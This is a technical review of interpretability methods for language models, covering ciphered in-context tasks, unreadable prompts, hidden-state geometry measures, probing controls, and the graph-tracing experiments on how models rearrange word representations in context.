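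| Dataset (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

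On the two sentiment datasets, every model did better with the bijective cipher, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. Results on the other datasets were less consistent. On HellaSwag, Qwen2.5 gained 9.5 points, but Gemma 2 lost half a point. OLMo scored close to the 25% expected from guessing in both conditions, so its scores are of little use for measuring learning.

On the Amazon reviews, Llama's gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty, as one would expect if the model was learning from the prompt. But on HellaSwag, the gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8. Fang and colleagues also tested the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further to follow instructions. Both scored higher overall, but neither had consistently larger gaps.

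### Is the irreversible condition a fair comparison?

The irreversible condition controls well for task recognition. A model that only recognised the task from the remaining readable words should do about equally well in both conditions, so the gaps on the sentiment datasets show that the models got some information from the enciphered words.

It is harder to say what the models learned. Random replacement makes the cipher impossible to reverse, but it also destroys every other regularity in the enciphered words, including which tokens go with which labels. In the worked example, "great" appears in a negative review and "lamp" in two positive ones. A model could label the kettle review negative because "great" appeared in a negative review earlier, without connecting "great" to "broken".

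A simple program could count how often each token appears with each label without knowing any English. It would score exactly the same on text enciphered with a bijective cipher as on the original, because renaming the tokens leaves the counts unchanged. Under random replacement, it would lose most of what it had learned about the replaced tokens. It would therefore show a gap like the one in the experiment, although it can't decipher anything. Choosing examples that share tokens with the test item would help this program too.

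HellaSwag allows a different shortcut, matching repeated words. In one example, the description is about a man at a piano, and the cipher replaces "piano" with "titled", which also appears in two of the four endings, including the correct one. A model that favours endings with words from the description could narrow the choice to those two without knowing what "titled" means. Random replacement would probably put a different word in each place, removing the clue. This kind of matching may account for some of Qwen2.5's large gain.

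Fang and colleagues accept that their method may not measure learning alone, but their conclusion that models can "decipher these novel tasks" is stronger than the accuracy gap supports. A better test would stop the model from learning the labels of the important tokens directly. The prompt could include unlabelled reviews in which "great" clearly replaces "broken", perhaps because people return items that are "great". None of the labelled examples would contain "great", and the final question would depend on it. A model that had worked out the replacement could then answer without being able to rely on counting labels. Running the counting program on the actual prompts would also take little compute and would show how much of the existing gap it can reproduce.

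### Does the model decode the words internally?

Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They replaced 30 common words with 30 others, applied the lens just before each replaced word, and compared how highly the model ranked the original word and its replacement.

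At first the original word ranked higher than its replacement, but as the model saw more examples, the replacement overtook it in the deeper layers. This trend did not appear when the researchers used a new random word each time.

Repetition could explain the change in ranking more simply than Fang and colleagues' suggestion that the model "starts to understand the cipher". In the bijective condition, the replacement keeps appearing in the prompt and the original never does. A model that makes recently seen words more likely, for example by using an induction circuit, would produce the same change without learning that the replacement stands for the original. The random condition does not rule this out, because its replacements rarely repeat. Fang and colleagues themselves call the evidence promising but weak, and report that they tried other ways of reading the hidden states without success.

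More convincing evidence would have to connect a replacement with the meaning of the word it replaced. For example, if "soup" consistently replaces "lamp", its hidden state might move closer to those of "bulb" and "switch" even if neither word has appeared in the prompt, which repetition alone would not explain.

### Strings that only look meaningless

The cipher gives ordinary words unfamiliar roles. A tester might instead use strings that look like junk, but some of these still have meaning to a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies strings that people find unreadable but that models can often turn back into ordinary sentences. One original sentence is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unreadable version begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7" and continues with words,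 punctuation and fragments of computer code.

They tested whether models could answer plain English questions about such strings. One set of 100 passages gave facts about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. Another consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. The researchers used two small models to make the strings and then tested five others, including GPT-4o. As a comparison, they shuffled the words of the original and added stray characters. The five new models' average scores were:

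| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with stray characters | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string | 80% | 54% |

The strings therefore work on models that were not used to make them. Melamed and McCabe (2023) had already reported in *Prompts have evil twins* that unreadable prompts could produce much the same behaviour as ordinary ones, and that they carried over between models.

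Surviving keywords explain much of this. The unreadable version of the sentence about Carly still contains every distinct word from the original, including all the numbers. When Duan and colleagues tried to make strings without the original words, performance fell considerably. The questions also help. In one passage from the first set, a company called EcoGardens launches a packaging initiative, and one of the questions is which company launched it. A model only has to find the company's name in the string. Duan and colleagues found that the hidden states for an unreadable passage became much more like those for the original once the model had read the relevant words of the question. The model may be using the question to work out how the keywords fit together.

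Keywords do not explain everything, because the shuffled versions also kept the original words and did much worse. Word order, or something in the added material, must also help. One string, made from a sentence about a share price, lacks the original words "increased" and "by" but contains the German word *durch*, which can mean "by".

Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with versions that kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems with the 70% version and 75% with the unreadable strings. The shuffled text is a fairer test of the keyword explanation, because removing tokens can make a problem impossible to solve. The 70% version of the starfish problem, for example, leaves out the number 14.

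Ignoring much of a prompt is also normal for language models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that more than 99.5% of ordinary prompts still produced the same continuation after some of their tokens were removed. On average, about 24 tokens could be removed. The last token mattered most. Shuffling the remaining tokens produced continuations with almost no overlap with the original, so a continuation can depend on only a few words of the prompt and still depend on their order.

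### Can models learn from unreadable text?

Duan and colleagues then trained three models on their strings. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, made the instructions unreadable, and left the answers in ordinary English. GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of models trained on the readable instructions. It preferred the models trained on unreadable instructions between 47% and 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

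A model can learn a good deal from the answers alone, which makes this result less surprising. On a broad set of test questions, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with unreadable ones, and 51.6% with none. Having unreadable instructions rather than none helped the larger Llama-3-70B more. Its scores were 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%, in the same order.

A more specific experiment used unreadable arithmetic problems for both training and testing, with different problems in each. Four models trained this way averaged 31.8% on the new problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions and 11.9% when random tokens replaced the problems. Because the test problems were new, the models could not have recalled the answers. They must have learned something about reading this kind of string, though perhaps little more than which tokens to ignore.

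These strings are a poor test of whether a model can learn a new meaning, because they already contain much of that meaning. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) also describes differences between machine-made and human-written prompts at every stage of a model's processing. The hidden states for the two kinds of text will therefore probably form separate groups, even when the model gives the same answer to both. Comparing two sets of enciphered text that use the same words in different roles avoids this problem.

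## Measuring the geometry of hidden states

In the corridor example from the first section, a prompt names four rooms in a row "coffee", "epoch", "tea" and "age". To find out whether the hidden states have rearranged to fit the corridor, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, then averages each word's hidden states over part of the prompt. The researcher compares the distances between these averages with the distances between the rooms, then runs controls to check whether something simpler than learning the corridor could have produced a match.

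### One point for each word

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, introduced the graph-tracing task, in which a model reads a random walk over a hidden graph of linked nodes, each labelled with an unrelated everyday word, and predicts the next word. In a ring-shaped version, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, reflecting their ordinary meanings. By layer 26 they were on almost opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

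When the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, it is usually best to measure the hidden state at the last piece. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden states at earlier pieces cannot reflect the whole word. Most graph-tracing experiments avoid the problem by using single-token words.

A single hidden state also reflects whatever came just before the word, so the hidden state for "tea" after "epoch" differs from the one for "tea" after "age". Averaging over a word's occurrences reduces this effect, but averaging over the whole prompt would include occurrences from before the model had seen enough of the walk to learn anything. Park and colleagues therefore averaged each word's occurrences within the most recent 50 tokens, as did Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

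Over 50 tokens, a random walk on a 4 × 4 grid visits each corner only about twice and each central node about four times, so the averages for corner words are noisier. A word might not appear at all. To prevent this, Park and colleagues ran as many prompts as there were nodes, starting each walk at a different node.

Researchers also have to choose the length of the prompt. For their tests of what models could do with the new layout, Lepori and colleagues picked the length at which the hidden states matched the graph best, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. That was reasonable because they wanted to give the models a good chance. But the best score out of many would overestimate how well hidden states usually match a graph.

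### Energy and distance correlation

Suppose that each hidden state is a single number. At first, the words are arranged by ordinary meaning, with coffee at 0, tea at 1, age at 2 and epoch at 3. After a long prompt, they follow the corridor, with coffee at 0, epoch at 1, tea at 2 and age at 3. The distances are then:

| Pair | Steps apart in the corridor | Distance at first | Distance after a long prompt |
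|---|---|---|---|
| coffee–epoch | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| epoch–tea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tea–age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee–tea | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| epoch–age | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| coffee–age | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours. If hᵢ is the averaged hidden state of word i, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two of them, then:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over neighbouring pairs only

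The energy is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 at first and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 after the long prompt. A fall like this suggests that neighbours have moved closer together. However, the energy would also fall if all the hidden states shrank towards one point, and it would be zero if they all coincided, although the model would then have lost every distinction between the words. Lepori and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the same sum over all pairs:

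normalised energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs ÷ Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs

The six squared distances add up to 20 in both arrangements, so the normalised energy falls from 14/20 = 0.70 to 3/20 = 0.15. Halving every distance would leave both ratios unchanged. If the points almost coincide, though, the ratio depends on tiny differences that may be noise, so it helps to report the total spread as well. Park and colleagues dealt with the same problem by centring the hidden states and dividing by their standard deviation, and got similar but noisier results.

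The same normalised energy can mean different things on different graphs. If words were assigned to the points at random, the average score would equal the share of pairs that are neighbours, which is 3 out of 6 (0.50) for the corridor and 24 out of 120 (0.20) for a 4 × 4 grid. A score of 0.15 is the best possible for evenly spaced points in the corridor, but only a little better than chance on the grid, where hidden states laid out perfectly would score about 0.04. Noise in the averages pushes the score towards its chance level, so a longer window can improve the score just by making the averages more precise.

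Distance correlation uses all the pairs rather than just the neighbours. As Lepori and colleagues define it, it is the ordinary correlation between distances among hidden states and distances in the graph:

distance correlation = corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, steps from i to j), over all pairs

In the table, this means correlating the second column with each of the last two. Each of the three columns has an average of 10/6 and squared deviations that sum to 3.33. For the first arrangement, the products of the deviations sum to −0.67, so the correlation is −0.67/3.33 = −0.2. After the long prompt, the columns are identical, so the correlation is 1.0. On a grid, even a perfect layout scores slightly below 1, because graph distance is the number of steps along the grid, while the distance between hidden states is a straight line.

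Both measures can give good scores when the hidden states capture only part of the layout. If "coffee" and "epoch" were both at 0, and "tea" and "age" both at 3, the normalised energy would be 9/36 = 0.25 and the distance correlation 0.63, even though the hidden states would show only which half of the corridor each room was in. A single outlier can also make the normalised energy misleadingly low. If "age" moved very far from the other words, the energy would approach 1/3, well below chance, however the other three were arranged. Looking at the individual distances would reveal both problems.

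### Drawing the hidden states

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so researchers need a way to draw them on a page. The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. It subtracts the average hidden state h̄ from each hᵢ and computes the covariance matrix:

C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The principal components u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of C, ordered from largest variance to smallest. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along uₖ. The position of word i along component k is (hᵢ − h̄) · uₖ. A typical plot shows the words' positions along the first two components.

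A proof by Park and colleagues helps explain why such pictures can look like the graph. If hidden states have the lowest possible energy while keeping a set minimum spread in several directions, their first two components give a standard drawing of the graph on a plane. But the proof does not show that a model's hidden states meet this condition.

The first two components can also miss the structure being studied. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Energy and distance correlation use every dimension, but they would also mostly reflect the ordinary week, because its components have the most variance.

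Searching the later components, however, can turn up false patterns. Sixteen words can have up to 15 components, which gives 105 pairs to plot, and one of those plots may look like a ring by chance. Shapes can also have uninteresting causes. The researchers' square grids came out wider in the middle than at the edges because the walks visited the central words more often. Plots are useful for finding patterns, but a measure chosen in advance is better for testing them.

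### Comparing two sets of distances

Distance correlation is closely related to representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008 and which neuroscientists often use to compare models with brains. The hidden states of two systems are not directly comparable, because they may have different numbers of dimensions and nothing links the first number in one to the first number in the other. The distances within each system are comparable. If D and D′ are the tables of distances between the same items in the two systems, the score is:

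similarity = corr(Dᵢⱼ, D′ᵢⱼ), over all pairs

Some versions of the method use similarities instead of distances, or correlate ranks. Here it could compare the four words before and after the corridor prompt, or two models that have read the same prompt.

Two systems can match for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to have similar hidden states in early layers even in a network with random weights, so two random networks can look alike. In tests on image-recognition networks, a related measure rated a trained network and its retrained version as more alike than two random networks only after the researchers adjusted for similarity among the inputs. Ordinary word meanings could have the same effect in a graph-tracing experiment. If "coffee" and "tea" were neighbours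 in the graph, their hidden states would fit it before the model had read any of the walk.

A poor match can also mislead. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple networks that compute exactly the same function with different weights. For some types of solution, the similarities among hidden states could change freely without changing the output, so the score between two such networks fluctuated unpredictably. A model might likewise encode the corridor in a form that straight-line distances do not reveal. The score can also mostly reflect whichever features account for the most variance, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

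### Clusters

Some questions are about groups rather than maps. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained models on invented facts in which a key token, an invented token with no meaning, stood for a relation such as "mother". They wanted to know whether facts with the same relation formed clusters, so they used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

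cos(x, y) = x · y ÷ (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

cluster score = average cosine within clusters − average cosine between clusters

A score near zero means that facts with the same relation are no more alike than other facts, and a higher score means tighter or better separated clusters. The score also depends on any component that all the vectors share. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995. The difference between the two vectors doesn't change, so a cluster score could change during training just because a shared component grew or shrank.

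The clusters in this experiment could also have a simpler cause. Wu and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of a prompt made of a name and the key token, and each relation had its own key token. Prompts about the same relation therefore ended in the same token, which could make their hidden states similar even if the model had learned nothing about the relation. One could test this by giving each key token a random mixture of facts from several relations. If training still produced equally clear clusters, that would suggest they come from the shared token rather than the shared relation.

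### Paths through a sequence

Averaging discards the order in which the words came. To study order, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply it turned. If xₖ is the hidden state of the k-th token at some layer, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the turn between two steps is:

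cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁ · vₖ ÷ (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

A straight path has a turn of 0°, a right-angled corner 90° and a complete reversal 180°. The curvature of a sequence is the average of its turns, and straightening is the fall in curvature between the first layer and a later one:

straightening at layer p = curvature at the first layer − curvature at layer p

The natural baseline for curvature is about 120°, not 90°. Each turn is about this size when the points are unrelated, have similar lengths and lie in a space with many dimensions, because the step away from a point partly reverses the step towards it. A curvature of 100° may therefore be a sign of some order, even though it is a sharp turn.

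Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening because a straighter path might let the model predict the next hidden state by continuing in the same direction. But the path could be crooked even if the hidden states matched the map very well. A random walk often doubles back, for example from coffee to epoch and back to coffee. If the hidden states matched the corridor perfectly, with the same point for a room on every visit, the path would turn through 180° there. Straightening therefore can't replace normalised energy.

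Repeated formatting can also straighten a path. Hosseini and colleagues found that, in question-and-answer prompts, the path through the tokens introducing each answer became straighter as examples accumulated, while the path through the answers did not change consistently. Averaging over the whole prompt would have mixed these two results.

They also report Menger curvature, the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three points. Because they first scale every step to length one, the Menger curvature at a turn of angle c is 2 sin(c/2). It averages a different function of the same angles, so its agreement with the first measure is not independent confirmation.

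### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of hidden states spreads over. It uses the eigenvalues from principal component analysis:

participation ratio = (Σ λₖ)² ÷ Σ λₖ²

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 5 if it is spread equally over five. Two directions with variances of 3 and 1 give (3 + 1)²/(3² + 1²) = 1.6, which is less than 2 because the variances are unequal. A fall in the ratio suggests that the arrangement of hidden states has become simpler, though it doesn't show what the new arrangement is.

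*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio is highly biased with few samples, and proposes a corrected version. Hosseini and colleagues computed the ratio on paths of seven tokens. Seven points can spread over at most six directions, however many dimensions the model has, so their values do not estimate the dimensionality of the model's hidden states in general. Comparing short and long prompts at the same path length is more reasonable, since the limit is the same for both.

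Noise can be an even bigger problem. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that when each point is an average over m contexts, the noise left in the averages adds roughly the same variance to every direction:

measured covariance ≈ true covariance + (σ²/m) I

Here σ² is how much a token's hidden state varies between contexts, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the true variance is 10 in one direction and zero in all others. If noise adds 0.01 to each of 4,000 directions, the ratio rises from 1 to about 25. A finite sample also makes large variances look larger and small ones smaller, which biases the ratio downwards. The paper splits the contexts in half and counts only the variation that both halves share, since the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other.

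### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it has not seen, the hidden states must contain information that distinguishes them. But the probe might have learned much of the distinction during its own training, for example by identifying each word from its hidden state and memorising that "dog" is usually a noun.

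Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a number. Nothing about English grammar helps with this control task, so a probe can learn it only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

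selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, using 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe and hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Probe with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Probe with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
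| Linear probe, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

A linear probe only weighs and adds up the numbers in a hidden state, while the other probes can also combine them in more complicated ways. The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could memorise random tags nearly as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that grammar is laid out clearly in the hidden states. In the last two rows, the probe on the trained second layer was barely more accurate than the probe on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, which would explain its lower selectivity.

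Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole approach. They think that the purpose of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between a tag T and a hidden state R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe available, even if it is good at memorising. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising when people learn words that way, and note that a look-up table would be the best solution to the control task.

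A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about English rather than about the model. They accept that hidden states may make information easier to extract, and suggest that researchers define ease of extraction more carefully, but they don't define it themselves. Most people who use probes surely want to know how easily information can be extracted, so the objection is strongest against claims about how much information a model has.

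*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the fewest bits needed to send the correct tags to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A simple rule that works for many words takes fewer bits to send than a long list of memorised words. The paper reports that this method does not need the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

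A result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on the assumption that a probe's score on a control task reflects only what the probe itself learned. The paper tested a probe that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it learned less by itself than the alternatives. The likely reason is that hidden states record which word is present, and a random tag depends only on the word. A high control score may therefore come partly from the hidden states, in which case subtracting it removes more than the probe's own contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, a stronger conclusion than these criticisms support.

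Researchers need to change control tasks before using them to test words with new roles. In the corridor, "coffee" is arbitrarily assigned to the first room and "epoch" to the second, and each word keeps its role throughout the prompt. The real labels are as arbitrary as the random ones, so a probe trained on this one corridor could score perfectly on both by recognising the four words. Its selectivity would then be zero even if the model had learned the layout. The researcher should instead train the probe on many prompts that assign the words to different rooms, then test it on new assignments, so that it can't identify the room from the word alone.

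*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the control task in a similar way. The researchers copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it had to answer directly, then trained probes to predict which copied states would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

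### Controls to ask for

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the hidden states fixed, randomly reassigns the words to nodes many times, and recalculates the score each time. If the true assignment does no better than most of the shuffled ones, the match could be luck. The corridor is too small for this test to be convincing. Its four words have 24 possible orders, and two of them, the correct order and its reverse, give the best score of 0.15. A perfect match would therefore occur by chance one time in twelve. A grid of 16 words has far more arrangements, so a perfect match there is very unlikely to be luck.

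When related words happen to be neighbours, their ordinary meanings may contribute to the geometry, and shuffling the labels cannot show whether they do. To rule this out, the researcher has to run new prompts with new random assignments of the words. Lepori and colleagues used 50 such prompts for one of their plots of how the geometry changes.

Shuffling the prompt tests whether its order matters. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the tokens within ordinary passages, much of the straightening disappeared. Shuffling a random walk would keep the number of visits to each word but remove the information about which words are neighbours. However, this test could not distinguish learning the graph from attention just mixing a little of the previous word into each hidden state. If attention does that, neighbours will also become more alike, and shuffling the walk will remove that effect too.

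Testing an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the network's design and the choice of inputs. In the ELMo results, a network that had learned nothing about context came within 0.3 points of a trained layer. If an untrained transformer also produced a low normalised energy in the graph-tracing task, the low energy would be weak evidence of what a trained model had learned.

Results should also cover several layers. In Gemma 2 27B, Hosseini and colleagues found that straightening of ordinary text peaked between layers 15 and 25 and then declined, perhaps because the last layers convert hidden states into predictions. Reporting only the best layer has the same drawback as reporting only the best prompt length. A fair method is to choose the layer using one set of word assignments and report its score on another.

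A result from one trained network may not hold for another with the same design. Researchers can check this in a small network by training several copies from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the amount by which a token's hidden state varied with context differed between seeds by a factor of 700. Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model, but they can at least repeat the measurement on models from several families, with new words and new walks each time.

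## How representations rearrange when words get new roles in context

Park and colleagues built the graph-tracing task to test whether a prompt can change what a word stands for inside a model. In their example, if a prompt describes a new product called "strawberry", the model should represent the word differently from the fruit. The idea comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts. A hidden graph makes these relations easy to control because a word's role in the task depends only on which words are next to it in the graph.

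### The graph-tracing task

In the main version, 16 common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" fill a 4 × 4 grid at random. The prompt is a random walk on the grid, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", with no explanation or picture of the grid. The researchers also used a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of walking around it.

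The model's score, here for Llama 3.1 8B, was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. If the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, it scores 0.7.

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) later reproduced the experiment, with accuracy reaching about 0.90 on the 4 × 4 grid after roughly 1,000 tokens. Plots of the hidden states' first two principal components came to look like the graph, and the hidden states' Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues saw the same sequence in four other models from the Llama and Gemma families. Lepori and colleagues found similar layouts in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, although for some combinations of model and graph, the layout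 matched the graph early and then matched it less well.

Because the layout forms before the predictions improve, Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the graph's structure and that this reorganisation lets it predict valid steps. They suggest that longer prompts might give models other new abilities in the same way. They also point to experiments by Garvert and colleagues (2017), in which people saw pictures in an order set by a random walk on a graph, and their brain activity came to reflect that graph.

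The timing fits this account but does not establish it, because two processes that depend on the same evidence can finish at different times without one causing the other. Park and colleagues call their causal tests preliminary, and the 2026 reproduction argues that ordinary copying could produce both the accuracy and the layout.

### Could the model just be repeating what it has read?

Park and colleagues considered a simple form of copying, in which the model repeats a neighbour it has already seen beside the current word. They assumed that such a model would score 1 if the current word had appeared before and 0 if it had not. If each of n words is equally likely at every position, the expected score after l tokens is:

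expected score = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, this gives 0.87 after 50 tokens. A second version, which requires a word to appear twice, gives 0.60. The researchers compared both curves with Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. Neither curve had this shape, so they concluded that memorisation could not explain the results.

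This rules out two idealised forms of copying, but not copying in general. Both formulas assume perfect recall after one or two sightings. A model that copied less reliably, needing several sightings before it gave a neighbour much probability, would improve more slowly. On honeycomb graphs of 48 to 286 words, Llama generally did worse than both formulas predicted. Park and colleagues say this might indicate a different process, but a score below what copying could achieve is not evidence that the model did something more sophisticated.

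### Why the energy falls

Park and colleagues propose that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement. The model's first two principal components came close to standard drawings of the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95, which is consistent with their proof. The match was weaker for the honeycomb, at about 0.75.

They also suggest a reason for the sudden improvement. Suppose a prompt about the corridor has shown only that coffee is next to epoch and that tea is next to age. Putting coffee and epoch at one point and tea and age at another gives zero energy over the known links but does not show how the two pairs fit together. A useful map can appear only once the known links join up. Physicists study a similar change in percolation, where adding random links to a network suddenly connects most of it. Consistent with this, the point at which accuracy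 began to rise faster came later for larger graphs and followed a power law.

Park and colleagues call the analogy loose, because testing it properly would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. A more basic difficulty is that each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, so the links it has followed always form a single connected piece. Percolation could explain the jump on a grid explored this way only if the model failed to register or retain some of those links.

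Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom worked on the original study, argue in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* that falling energy is a by-product of averaging. In their account, attention repeatedly averages each word with its neighbours in the graph, which preserves gradual variation across the graph and removes sharp differences between neighbouring words.

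The corridor shows how this works. Suppose that each layer moves a word halfway towards the average of its neighbours. The table shows what one layer does to two patterns, one that slopes along the corridor and one that alternates:

| Room | Sloping pattern | After one layer | Alternating pattern | After one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| epoch | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| tea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
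| age | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The alternating pattern disappears at once, while the sloping one keeps the rooms in order. The researchers assign words to the graph at random, so most differences in ordinary meaning vary irregularly between neighbours, and averaging weakens them. This would explain why "apple" and "orange" moved apart on the ring. The gradual differences survive and still separate neighbours, which would explain why the energy never reaches zero. When Yang and colleagues rescaled Llama's hidden states to the same overall size at each layer, total energy fell through the layers but energy in the most gradual patterns rose.

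In the table, the rooms at the ends also move closer to their neighbours, much like the squeezed edges of Park and colleagues' grids. Yang and colleagues agree that the number of visits matters there, but attribute its effect to attention, which gives more weight to words that occur more often.

Their theory predicts that models should tolerate occasional errors in the prompt. To test this, they made 1% of steps jump to a random word. With enough context, Llama's predictions contained no invalid steps. This is a weak test, because a model that just predicted the most common next words would also ignore such rare errors. The theory also assumes certain kinds of attention without explaining how training produces them. Yang and colleagues report that these kinds account for more than 70% of the connections in a real model.

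### Words that already have an order

Unlike a set of unrelated words, the days of the week already have an order that a prompt can contradict. When Park and colleagues arranged the days around a ring in a shuffled order, the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth principal components, while the first two still reflected the usual order. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an earlier workshop version of the study, describes this as overriding the old meaning by building a representation in other dimensions.

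The new ring is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven days can go around a ring in 360 orders, and seven points have at most 15 pairs of components to plot. If each plot showed the days in a random order, the correct order would appear in at least one plot no more than about 4% of the time. The energy along the third and fourth components also fell as the prompt grew, as expected if the prompt was creating the ring.

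At first, the model predicted days that were neighbours in the ordinary week. That tendency dropped sharply, then faded slowly as the model switched to the new order. Yet the ordinary week still accounted for more of the variation in its hidden states than the new ring did, at least at the layer plotted. The largest pattern in a set of hidden states is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for the answer. The result also suggests a limit to the averaging theory. Averaging should weaken the ordinary week, which is an irregular pattern on the shuffled ring, but the pattern was evidently strong enough to survive.

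New layouts do not seem to occupy a fixed subspace in the model either. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Jack Ransome repeated the grid task ten times with each word in the same position, and the first two components spanned nearly the same plane each time. When the same words moved to new positions, the planes barely overlapped. This would make sense if the model builds each layout by mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours, rather than fitting the words onto a general-purpose map.

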